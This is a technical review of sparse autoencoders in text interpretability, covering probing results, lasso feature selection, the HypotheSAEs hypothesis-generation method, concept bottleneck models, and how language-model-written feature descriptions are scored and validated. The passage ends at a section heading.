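Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features help predict labels. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the model's activations on the last token. A classifier trained on these activations is called a probe.

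To build an SAE probe, they passed the activations through an existing SAE and kept the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to these features. The competing probes used the original activations and included ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

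The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the other probes. For each dataset, they chose the probe with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC was slightly lower with SAE probes included.

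They had expected SAE features to help most when data were poor, since a few features that match concepts should be harder to overfit. They reduced the training set to as few as 2 examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average. (With flipped labels the validation data were also corrupted, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

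SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A reader could not have predicted this from the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms".

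An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's maximum over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled tokens this way on a random subset of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also learn which tokens to use, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

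All of these probes used SAEs that other researchers had trained on general text. An SAE trained on the dataset under study might do better, because its features wouldn't represent irrelevant subjects.

### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Peng and colleagues accept these results but dispute that they make SAEs useless. They agree that SAEs do worse than simple methods at probing and at steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it mention, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. In both tasks, researchers choose the concept before they start. For probing, they can train a logistic regression on labelled examples of the concept, and for steering, they can ask for it in a prompt.

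Unlike those two methods, an SAE can list concepts that nobody has thought of. A researcher can then check which concepts predict an outcome such as clicks on headlines.

Peng and colleagues also argue that a feature's mistakes matter less in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has suggested "mentions surprise", a language model can mark every headline for surprise, and the researcher can test those marks against clicks without using the feature again. A feature that missed a third of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector but could still have suggested the right idea.

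Their main evidence is the hypothesis-generation study. On headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from SAE features were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Selecting entries of the embedding directly, without the SAE, also produced worse hypotheses. Peng and Movva co-wrote both papers and drew the distinction after the negative results appeared, so independent tests would carry more weight. One useful test would run the same procedure on Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs, to see how many of the hypotheses depend on training.

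The probing study includes a small test of whether SAEs help researchers discover flaws in a dataset, with mixed results. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most. They acknowledge that such a classifier shows only the most relevant pattern, while an SAE can separate several.

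Peng and colleagues accept more of the criticism of sparse autoencoders for prediction than for discovery. They explain the probing results by arguing that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original activations, which leaves less to predict a concept from. The features are computed from those activations, so they can't contain anything new about the label. But this limits only the best possible predictor. With little data, or a classifier as simple as logistic regression, a good set of features could still improve predictions by making the relevant information easier to use. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this benefit in 113 datasets and rarely found it.

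So the original activations or embeddings are usually the better starting point for anyone who only wants the highest AUC. Peng and colleagues claim that SAE features keep much of the original representation's predictive power, and the loss can be modest. In Movva and colleagues' preference data, the SAE features' gain over chance was about a sixth smaller than the embeddings' gain.

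## The lasso and the number of features kept

An SAE trained on political speeches may produce thousands of features, most of which have little to do with the speaker's party. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, drops some of the features while it fits a regression.

### Why some coefficients become exactly zero

Ordinary linear regression chooses the coefficients β that minimize the squared error between the outcome y and the prediction Xβ. The lasso adds a charge for large coefficients, known as an L1 penalty:

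½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, where ‖β‖₁ = |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_M|.

The researcher sets λ. At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and a larger λ makes the coefficients smaller.

The effect is easiest to see when the columns of X are centred, uncorrelated and scaled to a squared length of 1. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each feature. If bⱼ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, the lasso picks the βⱼ that minimizes

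½(βⱼ − bⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|.

Take a feature with bⱼ = 0.05 and set λ to 0.10. Raising its coefficient from 0 to 0.01 lowers the first term by 0.00045 but raises the penalty by 0.001, so the coefficient stays at zero. For a feature with bⱼ = 0.50, the same step lowers the first term by 0.00495, well above the cost of 0.001. Further steps keep paying until the coefficient reaches 0.40, where the saving from a small step equals λ. In general,

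βⱼ = sign(bⱼ) × max(|bⱼ| − λ, 0).

So the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. Four features might look like this:

| Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.10 | Lasso, λ = 0.20 | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last column shows ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients instead (here with a weight of 0.125). It divides every coefficient by 1.25 and removes none. The square of a tiny coefficient is much smaller than the coefficient itself, so ridge regression barely penalizes coefficients near zero.

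The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, here from 0.50 to 0.40, so they understate the effects. Researchers who want to know the size of an effect usually fit a new regression, without the penalty, using only the features the lasso kept. They also need to put the features on a common scale before fitting the lasso. A length recorded in thousands of words has smaller values than the same length recorded in words, so it needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and the lasso would penalize it more.

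### Searching for exactly H features

A researcher usually knows how many features they are willing to read but not which λ to use. In the example, the lasso keeps three features when 0.05 ≤ λ < 0.12 and two when 0.12 ≤ λ < 0.30.

A binary search finds a value of λ that keeps the desired number of features. To keep three, the researcher could start halfway between 0 and 0.50, at λ = 0.25. This keeps only two features, so λ is too high. Halving it to 0.125 still keeps two, and halving it again to 0.0625 keeps three. Movva, Peng and colleagues use this kind of search to get exactly H non-zero coefficients on an SAE's features. For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the squared error with the logistic regression loss. The coefficients then have no simple formula, but small ones still become exactly zero.

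### Correlated features

Real features are correlated, which can make the lasso's choice between them arbitrary. Suppose the outcome is a bad restaurant review and two features, "rude staff" and "slow service", have a correlation of 0.9. When each is used alone, their coefficients are 0.50 and 0.48. With λ = 0.40, the lasso gives "rude staff" a coefficient of 0.10. The remaining association between "slow service" and the outcome is 0.48 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.39, which is below λ, so the lasso sets the coefficient of "slow service" to zero.

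Another sample of reviews might give 0.48 for "rude staff" and 0.50 for "slow service". The lasso would then keep "slow service" and drop "rude staff", although the data have hardly changed. A feature with a zero coefficient may therefore still be related to the outcome, since the lasso may have dropped it only because a similar feature did slightly better in this sample.

The elastic net reduces this problem by adding a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty. Adding ½‖β‖² to the example gives coefficients of about 0.04 and 0.02, so the model keeps both features. If the sample changed as described, the two coefficients would swap values, but both features would remain in the model. Another precaution is to repeat the selection on random halves of the data and count how often each feature is selected.

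### Selection without regard to meaning

The lasso keeps predictive features whether or not a person can read them, and its penalty can even favour mixtures. Suppose annotators like compliance and formatting equally, the two are uncorrelated, and each has a coefficient of 0.30. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which is 0.60. A single column equal to (compliance + formatting) / √2 makes the same prediction with a coefficient of 0.42, so its penalty is smaller. If all three columns are available, the lasso keeps the mixture and drops both readable columns at any λ below 0.42. Readable results therefore depend on extracting readable features before applying the lasso.

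### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues developed HypotheSAEs, a method that uses an SAE, the lasso and language models to produce short statements about which texts are associated with which outcomes, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

"Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation" trains an SAE on text embeddings, then uses the lasso to choose 20 features that predict the outcome. GPT-4o describes each feature, and each description becomes a hypothesis. The paper justifies selecting features before describing them by proving that a description that closely matches a feature must predict the outcome nearly as well as the feature does.

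GPT-4o-mini reads held-out texts and marks whether each of the 20 hypotheses applies. The researchers then regress the outcome on all 20 sets of marks together and count a hypothesis as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20 tests). The joint regression penalizes repetition, because two hypotheses that apply to the same texts explain the same differences in the outcome. The test uses neither the SAE activations nor the shrunken lasso coefficients.

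They ran the method on three datasets:

- Headlines: The news site Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The task is to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate, with 8,800 pairs for training and 4,400 held out.
- Yelp: The outcome is the rating in a restaurant review, from one to five stars, with 200,000 reviews for training and 10,000 held out.
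- Congress: The outcome is the party of a speaker in the US Congress of 2005–07, with 114,000 speech excerpts for training and 12,000 held out.

The headline experiment trained the SAE on single headlines, then subtracted one headline's activations from the other's in each pair. The preference studies instead subtracted one embedding from the other before training the SAE.

The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, each of which also produced 20 hypotheses. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, and a lasso picks the topics that predict the outcome. NLParam trains a supervised network and uses a language model to label its inner features. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then to propose new ones from the examples those hypotheses got wrong. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses and the performance of all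 20 together. For Yelp, performance is R², the share of the variance in ratings that the regression explains.

| Method | Headlines: significant | AUC | Yelp: significant | R² | Congress: significant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

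In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. HypotheSAEs had a smaller lead in prediction. On headlines, it found three times as many significant hypotheses as NLParam, but its gain in AUC over chance was only about a fifth larger (0.193 compared with 0.160). Its hypotheses overlapped less, which raises the number of significant hypotheses more than it raises the AUC.

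The methods also used different amounts of data on Yelp and Congress. NLParam and HypoGeniC send every training text to a language model, so the researchers limited them to 20,000 texts to control the cost. The difference in the number of significant hypotheses was largest on headlines, where every method could use the full training set.

None of the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs predicted the winning headline well by itself, as each had an AUC of at most 0.58. Mentioning surprise or shock was associated with a 16 percentage point higher chance of winning, and asking the reader a question with a 12 point lower chance. Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, we can conclude that the choice of headline affected clicks, but not which feature was responsible, since headlines differ in several ways at once.

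Some of the Congress hypotheses reflect the setting more than political views. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted a Republican speaker. This may be because Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party handles much of the routine business. Other hypotheses were about policy. For example, criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy predicted a Democrat.

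HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, with an R² of 0.775 against 0.755. The researchers argue that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses merely restate the rating. One of them, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", has an R² of 0.67 on its own. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning. Reviews that mention food poisoning average 2.3 stars lower than others, but this hypothesis has an R² of only 0.02 because such reviews are rare. A finding can be useful to a restaurant owner even if it adds almost nothing to overall accuracy.

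The HypotheSAEs list for Yelp also has some repetition. At least five of its 15 significant hypotheses concern bad service or staff behaviour, and one general complaint about service and management has an R² of 0.61 by itself. With 200,000 reviews, the lasso can keep several correlated features if each adds a little to the prediction.

### Known answers, earlier findings and costs

The researchers also tested the method on a task with a known answer. They labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of the five most common topics, and used each method to generate five hypotheses. For each topic, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the topic's articles that a hypothesis matches with the share of its matches that belong to the topic. HypotheSAEs averaged 0.58, BERTopic 0.48, and the other two methods 0.15.

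HypotheSAEs found the topic of *Simpsons* episodes almost perfectly, with a score of 0.92, but it described roads in the north-eastern United States too narrowly, as New York State routes. BERTopic did better than HypotheSAEs on one of the nine measures in these tests, the similarity in wording between hypotheses and topics for congressional bills.

On the Congress data, the researchers compared HypotheSAEs with 150 Republican and 150 Democratic phrases, each two or three words long, that Gentzkow and colleagues had found to distinguish the parties. Counts of these phrases had an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs produced 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74, more than doubling the gain over chance. Twenty-eight of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

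A description can also be clearer than a phrase. The phrase "oil companies" predicts a Democratic speaker, but it doesn't show whether the speaker is praising or criticizing them. The corresponding hypothesis is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

On headlines, five hypotheses that Batista and Ross had produced with a language model had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant.

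The full HypotheSAEs procedure took 18 minutes on the Congress data and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices. HypoGeniC took almost 10 hours and cost $11, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70, even though both used far fewer speeches. HypotheSAEs is cheaper because the SAE computes the features for every training text, and the language model only has to describe the 20 that the lasso selects. BERTopic took only 3 minutes and cost $0.19. With one description per feature instead of the best of three, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 and found 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15, with the same AUC of 0.70.

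### Features learned, active and kept

"The number of features" can mean M, the number the SAE learns; K, the number active on an average example; or H, the number the lasso keeps.

| Data | M | K | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 256 and 32 (two SAEs) | 8 and 4 | 20 |
| Yelp | 1,024 | 32 | 20 |
| Congress | 4,096 | 32 | 20 or 100 |
| Human preferences | 32 | 4 | no lasso |

A larger M tends to divide broad features into narrower ones. In an example from Movva, Peng and colleagues, an SAE for restaurant reviews with M = 16 and K = 4 might have one feature for any mention of price. With M = 32, it might have separate features for high and low prices. Raising K to 8 as well might let it capture minor details, such as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values also produce more features that are redundant or hard to interpret.

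If H is fixed, a larger M can make prediction harder. An average feature is active on a share K/M of the examples. In the Congress SAE this is 32/4,096, or 0.8%, so 20 average features would have only 0.16 activations per excerpt in total, and most excerpts would activate none of them. In the preference SAE it is 4/32, or 12.5%, so 20 average features would have 2.5 activations per pair. The features the lasso keeps are usually active more often than average, because common features explain more of the outcome. Even so, if it keeps only a few very narrow features, many examples will activate none of them, and the model can't tell those examples apart.

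The researchers therefore chose M and K together with H. They trained SAEs of several sizes, used the lasso to cut each one to H features, and compared the results on validation data. For headlines, pooling features from a large and a small SAE worked best, so that the lasso could pick both broad and narrow ones. A larger SAE didn't improve the AUC on headlines, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

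For preference data, Movva and colleagues found that going beyond M = 32 and K = 4 made the features more redundant and less readable while barely improving prediction. They judged the settings by how much the features overlapped and how many had descriptions that passed the test. The same values worked well on all seven datasets. They expect M may need to be larger when prompts and responses are more varied, and K when responses are long enough to differ in many ways.

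The contrast with Congress is plausible. Speeches cover every subject that Congress debates, while two answers to the same prompt share a subject.

Raising the number of hypotheses (H) has diminishing returns. On the Congress dataset, 15 of 20 hypotheses were significant, compared with 33 of 100, so 80 more hypotheses produced only 18 more significant ones. It is also harder for each hypothesis to reach significance in the regression with 100, because more of them overlap. But 20 was too few for this dataset, where cutting the features from 4,096 to 20 was the only step in the method that lowered the AUC.

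### Features that start as questions

Some methods avoid unreadable features by writing the descriptions first. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) built an embedding from yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question about a text, and the answers, coded as ones and zeros, form the embedding. Each feature's meaning is given by its question, so the features in any selected subset still have descriptions.

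QA-Emb was used to predict brain activity in three people, who listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and a regression predicted the scans from the answers. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. This was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an older set of 985 features based on which words occur together, and 5% higher than with embeddings from the language model BERT, but 7% lower than with the best embeddings from the larger LLaMA models.

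The researchers then used an elastic net to reduce the number of questions in QA-Emb. For one person, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.136 for the full set of questions and 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. So for this person, about 4% of the questions gave roughly 90% of the correlation.

Using fewer questions can also help when no regression weights them. In a separate test, Benara and colleagues measured how well the answers to 100 general questions separated texts of different classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They scored separation as the average distance between texts of different classes minus the average distance between texts of the same class. Keeping only the questions that GPT-4 selected as relevant to each dataset, about 26 on average, raised the score from 0.095 to 0.191. This distance weights every question equally, whereas a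 regression can give an irrelevant question a coefficient near zero.

The language models can answer a readable question incorrectly. They did little better than chance on "Is the input about math research?" when the other texts came from fields such as chemistry, because those texts also contained numbers and notation. Asking hundreds of questions about every text also takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the researchers trained one small model to answer all 674 questions at once. This model agreed with the original answers 88.5% of the time, and its predicted probabilities gave almost the same average correlation with the scans (0.113, compared with 0.114 for the original answers).

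QA-Emb also depends on GPT-4 generating the right questions. CQG-MBQA, a later method, derives its questions from the texts. It sorts a large collection of texts into clusters and prompts a language model to write questions whose answer is "yes" for texts in one cluster and "no" for texts in others. It then trains small models to predict the answers from an ordinary embedding. This can produce more than 16,000 questions, too many for a person to read.

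Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged such questions in levels. They divided the texts into clusters, then divided each cluster again, writing more specific questions each time. The second, third and fourth levels have 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions. They tested each level on judging how similar two sentences are, grouping texts and finding the passage that answers a query.

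The researchers measured the burden on a reader, which they call cognitive load, by counting the questions answered "yes" for both sentences in a pair, since these explain why the embedding treats the sentences as similar. More specific levels performed better but had a higher load. Moving from the third level to the fourth increased the load a great deal but improved performance only slightly, so the researchers consider the third level the best compromise.

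The method can also reduce the reader's load without changing the prediction. It computes similarity from the specific questions but shows the reader a broader question from a higher level in place of each one. Several specific questions often share the same broader one, so the list gets shorter.

The shorter list only approximates what the method used. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that a "yes" to the specific question implied a "yes" to the broader one a little over two-thirds of the time. In one example from Oda and colleagues, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text could easily fit the first question but not the second. Cognitive load is also only a count, and Oda and colleagues acknowledge that people need to evaluate the quality of the questions more fully.

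In another experiment, Oda and colleagues randomly removed questions from the specific levels until each had as many as a broader level. The levels performed about equally when a "yes" required a predicted probability above 0.3. At a threshold of 0.7, broad questions did better, especially in small sets, because most specific questions then had the answer "no" for nearly every text. An SAE with many narrow features has the same weakness when H is small. But the questions were chosen at random, and a lasso that could select useful ones might narrow the difference.

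### Accuracy with a fixed number of concepts

Researchers have studied this trade-off in images with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those concepts to predict the class, such as the species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that this restriction hardly affected accuracy in identifying birds and grading knee X-rays. People had already chosen and labelled useful concepts for both tasks, which removed much of the difficulty.

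Later models get their concepts automatically, so high accuracy is weaker evidence that the concepts mean anything. *VLG-CBM* (2024) compared learned concepts with a concept layer that had random weights. When the classifier could use many concepts, even the random ones gave almost the best possible accuracy. Enough random combinations of the input preserve most of its information, much as PCA does when it keeps every component, so the classifier can recover what it needs.

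The paper therefore recommends comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes).

Accuracy with random concepts dropped quickly as NEC fell. When NEC is low, each concept has to carry useful information by itself. For a regression with a single outcome, such as which of two answers wins, NEC equals H.

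With many classes, a model with a low NEC can still use many concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) trained a model with an NEC of 5 on a dataset of 200 bird species. The model had about 1,000 non-zero weights, spread over 253 concepts. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same NEC allowed 2,343 concepts. A person can check one class by reading roughly five concepts, but would have to read hundreds or thousands to understand the whole model.

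The paper proposes counting concepts per decision instead. This measure multiplies each concept's weight by its activation and counts how many concepts are needed, on average, to account for a chosen share of a prediction, such as 95%. With this count set to 5, the bird model could use 271 concepts and a skin lesion model could use 47, up from 29 with an NEC of 5. The extra concepts matter for a few images and add little to the explanation of the others.

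Studies also allow different numbers of concepts per class. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at an NEC of about 30, so its accuracies are a poor guide to the accuracy of models limited to five.

*AnyBottle* (2026) shows how accuracy grows with the total number of concepts. It trains a model to match a black-box classifier through a small set of selected concepts. On most of six image datasets, the model's accuracy equalled the black box's. It was within two percentage points on two others, which covered dog breeds and skin lesions, and higher than the black box's on a dataset of flowers. On three of the datasets, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the accuracy the model reached with its full set, and a few more gave 98%.

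Such curves give some support for using short lists of features, but image classes are a favourable case. People define species and objects largely by visible traits, so a few traits can be enough to identify them. A person's choice between two answers, by contrast, may depend on many considerations that each have only a small influence.

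## Putting features into words and what it costs in accuracy

The lasso can show that one column of an SAE predicts low restaurant ratings, but not what the column is about. To find out, someone has to read the reviews that activate it and work out what they share. Researchers now leave most of this reading to language models. A wrong description misleads the reader and predicts the outcome less well than the feature it describes.

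### Writing and checking a description

One language model writes the description from examples with high activations. A second, the checker, is given the description but not the activations, and marks which held-out examples the description fits. For the compliance feature, the checker answers A, B or neither for each new pair. If the description is good, the checker should tend to answer A when the activation is positive and B when it is negative.

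The choice of example texts affects how specific a feature's description is. Movva, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten texts from the top tenth of a feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth. On small datasets, the top tenth produced descriptions that were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders. They widened the range to the top fifth for Wikipedia articles and headlines, and to the top half for congressional bills. They treat the range as a setting to adjust because the right level of specificity depends on what the researcher wants to know.

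The preference studies use more extreme examples. Movva and colleagues draw five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values, and Wedgwood and colleagues take the five pairs with the largest absolute activations. Neither study needs separate contrasting examples, because one response in each pair already has more of the quality than the other. But the five most extreme pairs may share something that most of the feature's other pairs lack.

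### Three scores for a description

The three studies test descriptions on different examples and with different scores.

| Study | Test examples | Score | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva, Peng and colleagues | 100 texts with high and 100 with weak activations | F1 | Choose the best of three descriptions |
| Movva and colleagues | 300 random pairs with a non-zero activation | Pearson correlation | Choose the best of five, then drop the feature if the correlation isn't significant |
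| Wedgwood and colleagues | 100 pairs with large activations | p-value from a permutation test | Drop the feature if the result isn't significant |

For F1, recall is the share of high-activation texts that the checker marks, and precision is the share of marked texts that have high activations. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the checker marks 80 of the 100 high texts and 20 of the 100 weak ones, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. A description that fits all 200 texts, such as "is about a restaurant", has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore only slightly better than the score of a description that doesn't distinguish high texts from weak ones at all.

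The Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For preference data, the lists are the signed activations and the checker's marks, coded as 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. If four pairs have activations of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and marks of 1, 0, −1 and −1, the checker missed the weak difference in the second pair and got the other three pairs right, and the correlation is 0.95.

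A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a good match. The researchers shuffle the activations among the 100 pairs, measure how well the shuffled activations match the checker's marks, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match at least as well as the real data.

Wedgwood and colleagues' test uses only large activations, where the difference between the responses should be clearest. A description could pass it and still fail on the weak activations that make up much of Movva and colleagues' sample. Wedgwood and colleagues also instruct the checker to answer A or B whenever possible and to use "neither" only if it can't decide. When a description fits neither response, the checker may therefore guess from a related quality, such as tone, which could help a slightly wrong description pass.

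### How little a description needs to pass

The more features are tested, the more likely it is that a worthless description passes by chance. Each worthless description has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Among 32 of them, 1.6 would pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is about 81% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 32 features, each p-value must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%.

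The correction makes it less likely that a description passes by luck, but an inaccurate description can still pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, yet a description with that correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the feature's activations (0.18 squared). The other 97% could reflect something else.

Movva and colleagues also choose the best of five descriptions for each feature using the same scores that they then test for significance. Each feature therefore gets five chances to pass, but the correction for multiple testing counts only one. Counting all 160 descriptions as separate tests would raise the required correlation from 0.18 to about 0.21, so the omission matters less than how low the threshold is to begin with.

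The test on 100 pairs is also lenient. If the checker never answers "neither" and is scored only on how often it picks the side that the activation favours, guessing would get 50 right on average, and 67 would be enough to pass.

The correlation needed for significance also depends on the size of the test. A correlation of 0.06 would be significant with 3,000 pairs, while 100 random pairs would require about 0.31. The number of "readable" features is therefore hard to compare across studies. Many descriptions pass the test easily, and Movva and colleagues report high fidelity for most of their SAE features, especially on larger datasets. But a feature's correlation is much more informative than the fact that it passed.

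### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores themselves. They give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the first three activate the neuron. Four possible descriptions score as follows (the F1 column is worked out from the other two):

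| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

For a feature that responds to pets, recall is the same for the labels "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet" and "dog". F1 is highest for "pet" because it is high only when both recall and precision are high.

The researchers turned this idea into two checks. The first randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, making the concept too narrow. The second adds labels, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tested passed both checks, including F1 and the Pearson correlation. AUC, recall on highly activating inputs, and the common practice of scoring a description on a mixture of top-activating and random examples all failed.

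F1 and the Pearson correlation pass when the test covers the whole dataset, but the studies of headlines, reviews and preferences use only examples that activate the feature. If the test used only the dog and cat images, "animal" would look as good as "pet", because the bear, monkey and flamingo that show "animal" is too broad would be missing.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design. It tests each description on up to 50 examples from across the range of positive activations, 50 random examples where the feature is inactive, and up to 50 harder ones where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests only the other's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise treats a description as a hypothesis to test on new positive examples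 and difficult negative ones.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a description can be accurate and still fit many other features. "Complains about the staff" might describe five features in a restaurant SAE, and a reader couldn't tell from the description why the SAE has five of them. Harder negatives, such as examples that activate one of the other four features but not the one being described, would show that the description doesn't identify the feature.

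*DECODE* (2026) notes that testing one feature at a time can also miss feature absorption. In the maths example, a researcher also has to check the algebra feature to find the missing texts.

### High scores without reading the description

The way researchers build a test can reveal its answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the tests on Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions and scores for SAE features. In these tests, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

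The passages that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation in the middle. Chen therefore tried answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description or the text. On 500 random features of GPT-2 small, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples.

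Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code. If the marks in the negative examples fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and wouldn't clearly beat the language models. A second rule, which only counts the marks, doesn't depend on those positions and scored 0.969.

The language models may not have used these clues, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a high score on such a test can't show that a description is good when a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every result, along with a control that gives each feature another feature's description.

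Descriptions did carry information in a test without the position clue. Chen cut passages at random points and had a commercial model, Jev, predict the activations. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

The preference studies show the checker whole responses without marks, so these clues can't arise, but length could be a similar clue. Suppose a feature mostly tracks length and its description is "gives thorough, well-supported advice". A checker that tends to find longer responses more thorough would give the description a good score. Shuffling the descriptions would help here too. If many wrong descriptions also passed, the test would be measuring something the features share.

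### What people thought of the descriptions

Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects on preference in each of five datasets and kept the 47 that remained significant when they put each dataset's ten in one regression. They then asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate these features. The median rater found all 47 interpretable and 41 (87%) helpful for understanding what people prefer.

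The researchers rated interpretability by judging whether the description was clear and whether they could easily decide if a response fitted it. Movva and colleagues describe this exercise as a basic "sniff test". The researchers did not check the description against the feature's activations, so a clear description of the wrong concept would have passed. The perfect score therefore shows only that the language model writes clearly.

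A second check used explanations that some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote for why they preferred one response. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explanations, none of which had been given to the SAE, and used a language model to judge whether each matched any of the four features active on that pair of responses. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

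The second figure shows that many descriptions and explanations are general enough to match by accident. If the four features matched independently, each active feature would match about 21% of the time and each inactive one about 10%. So the descriptions capture some of what people said about these pairs, but a match is weak evidence about any single pair.

Each feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 explanations, and the most common one matched 866. The true agreement could be higher, because many explanations were short and people often can't say accurately why they chose something. It could also be lower, because a language model decided what counted as a match.

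Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point, since a short phrase rarely captures everything about a feature whose values vary continuously. They advise reading examples from across the feature's activation range before relying on its description.

### From an accurate description to an accurate prediction

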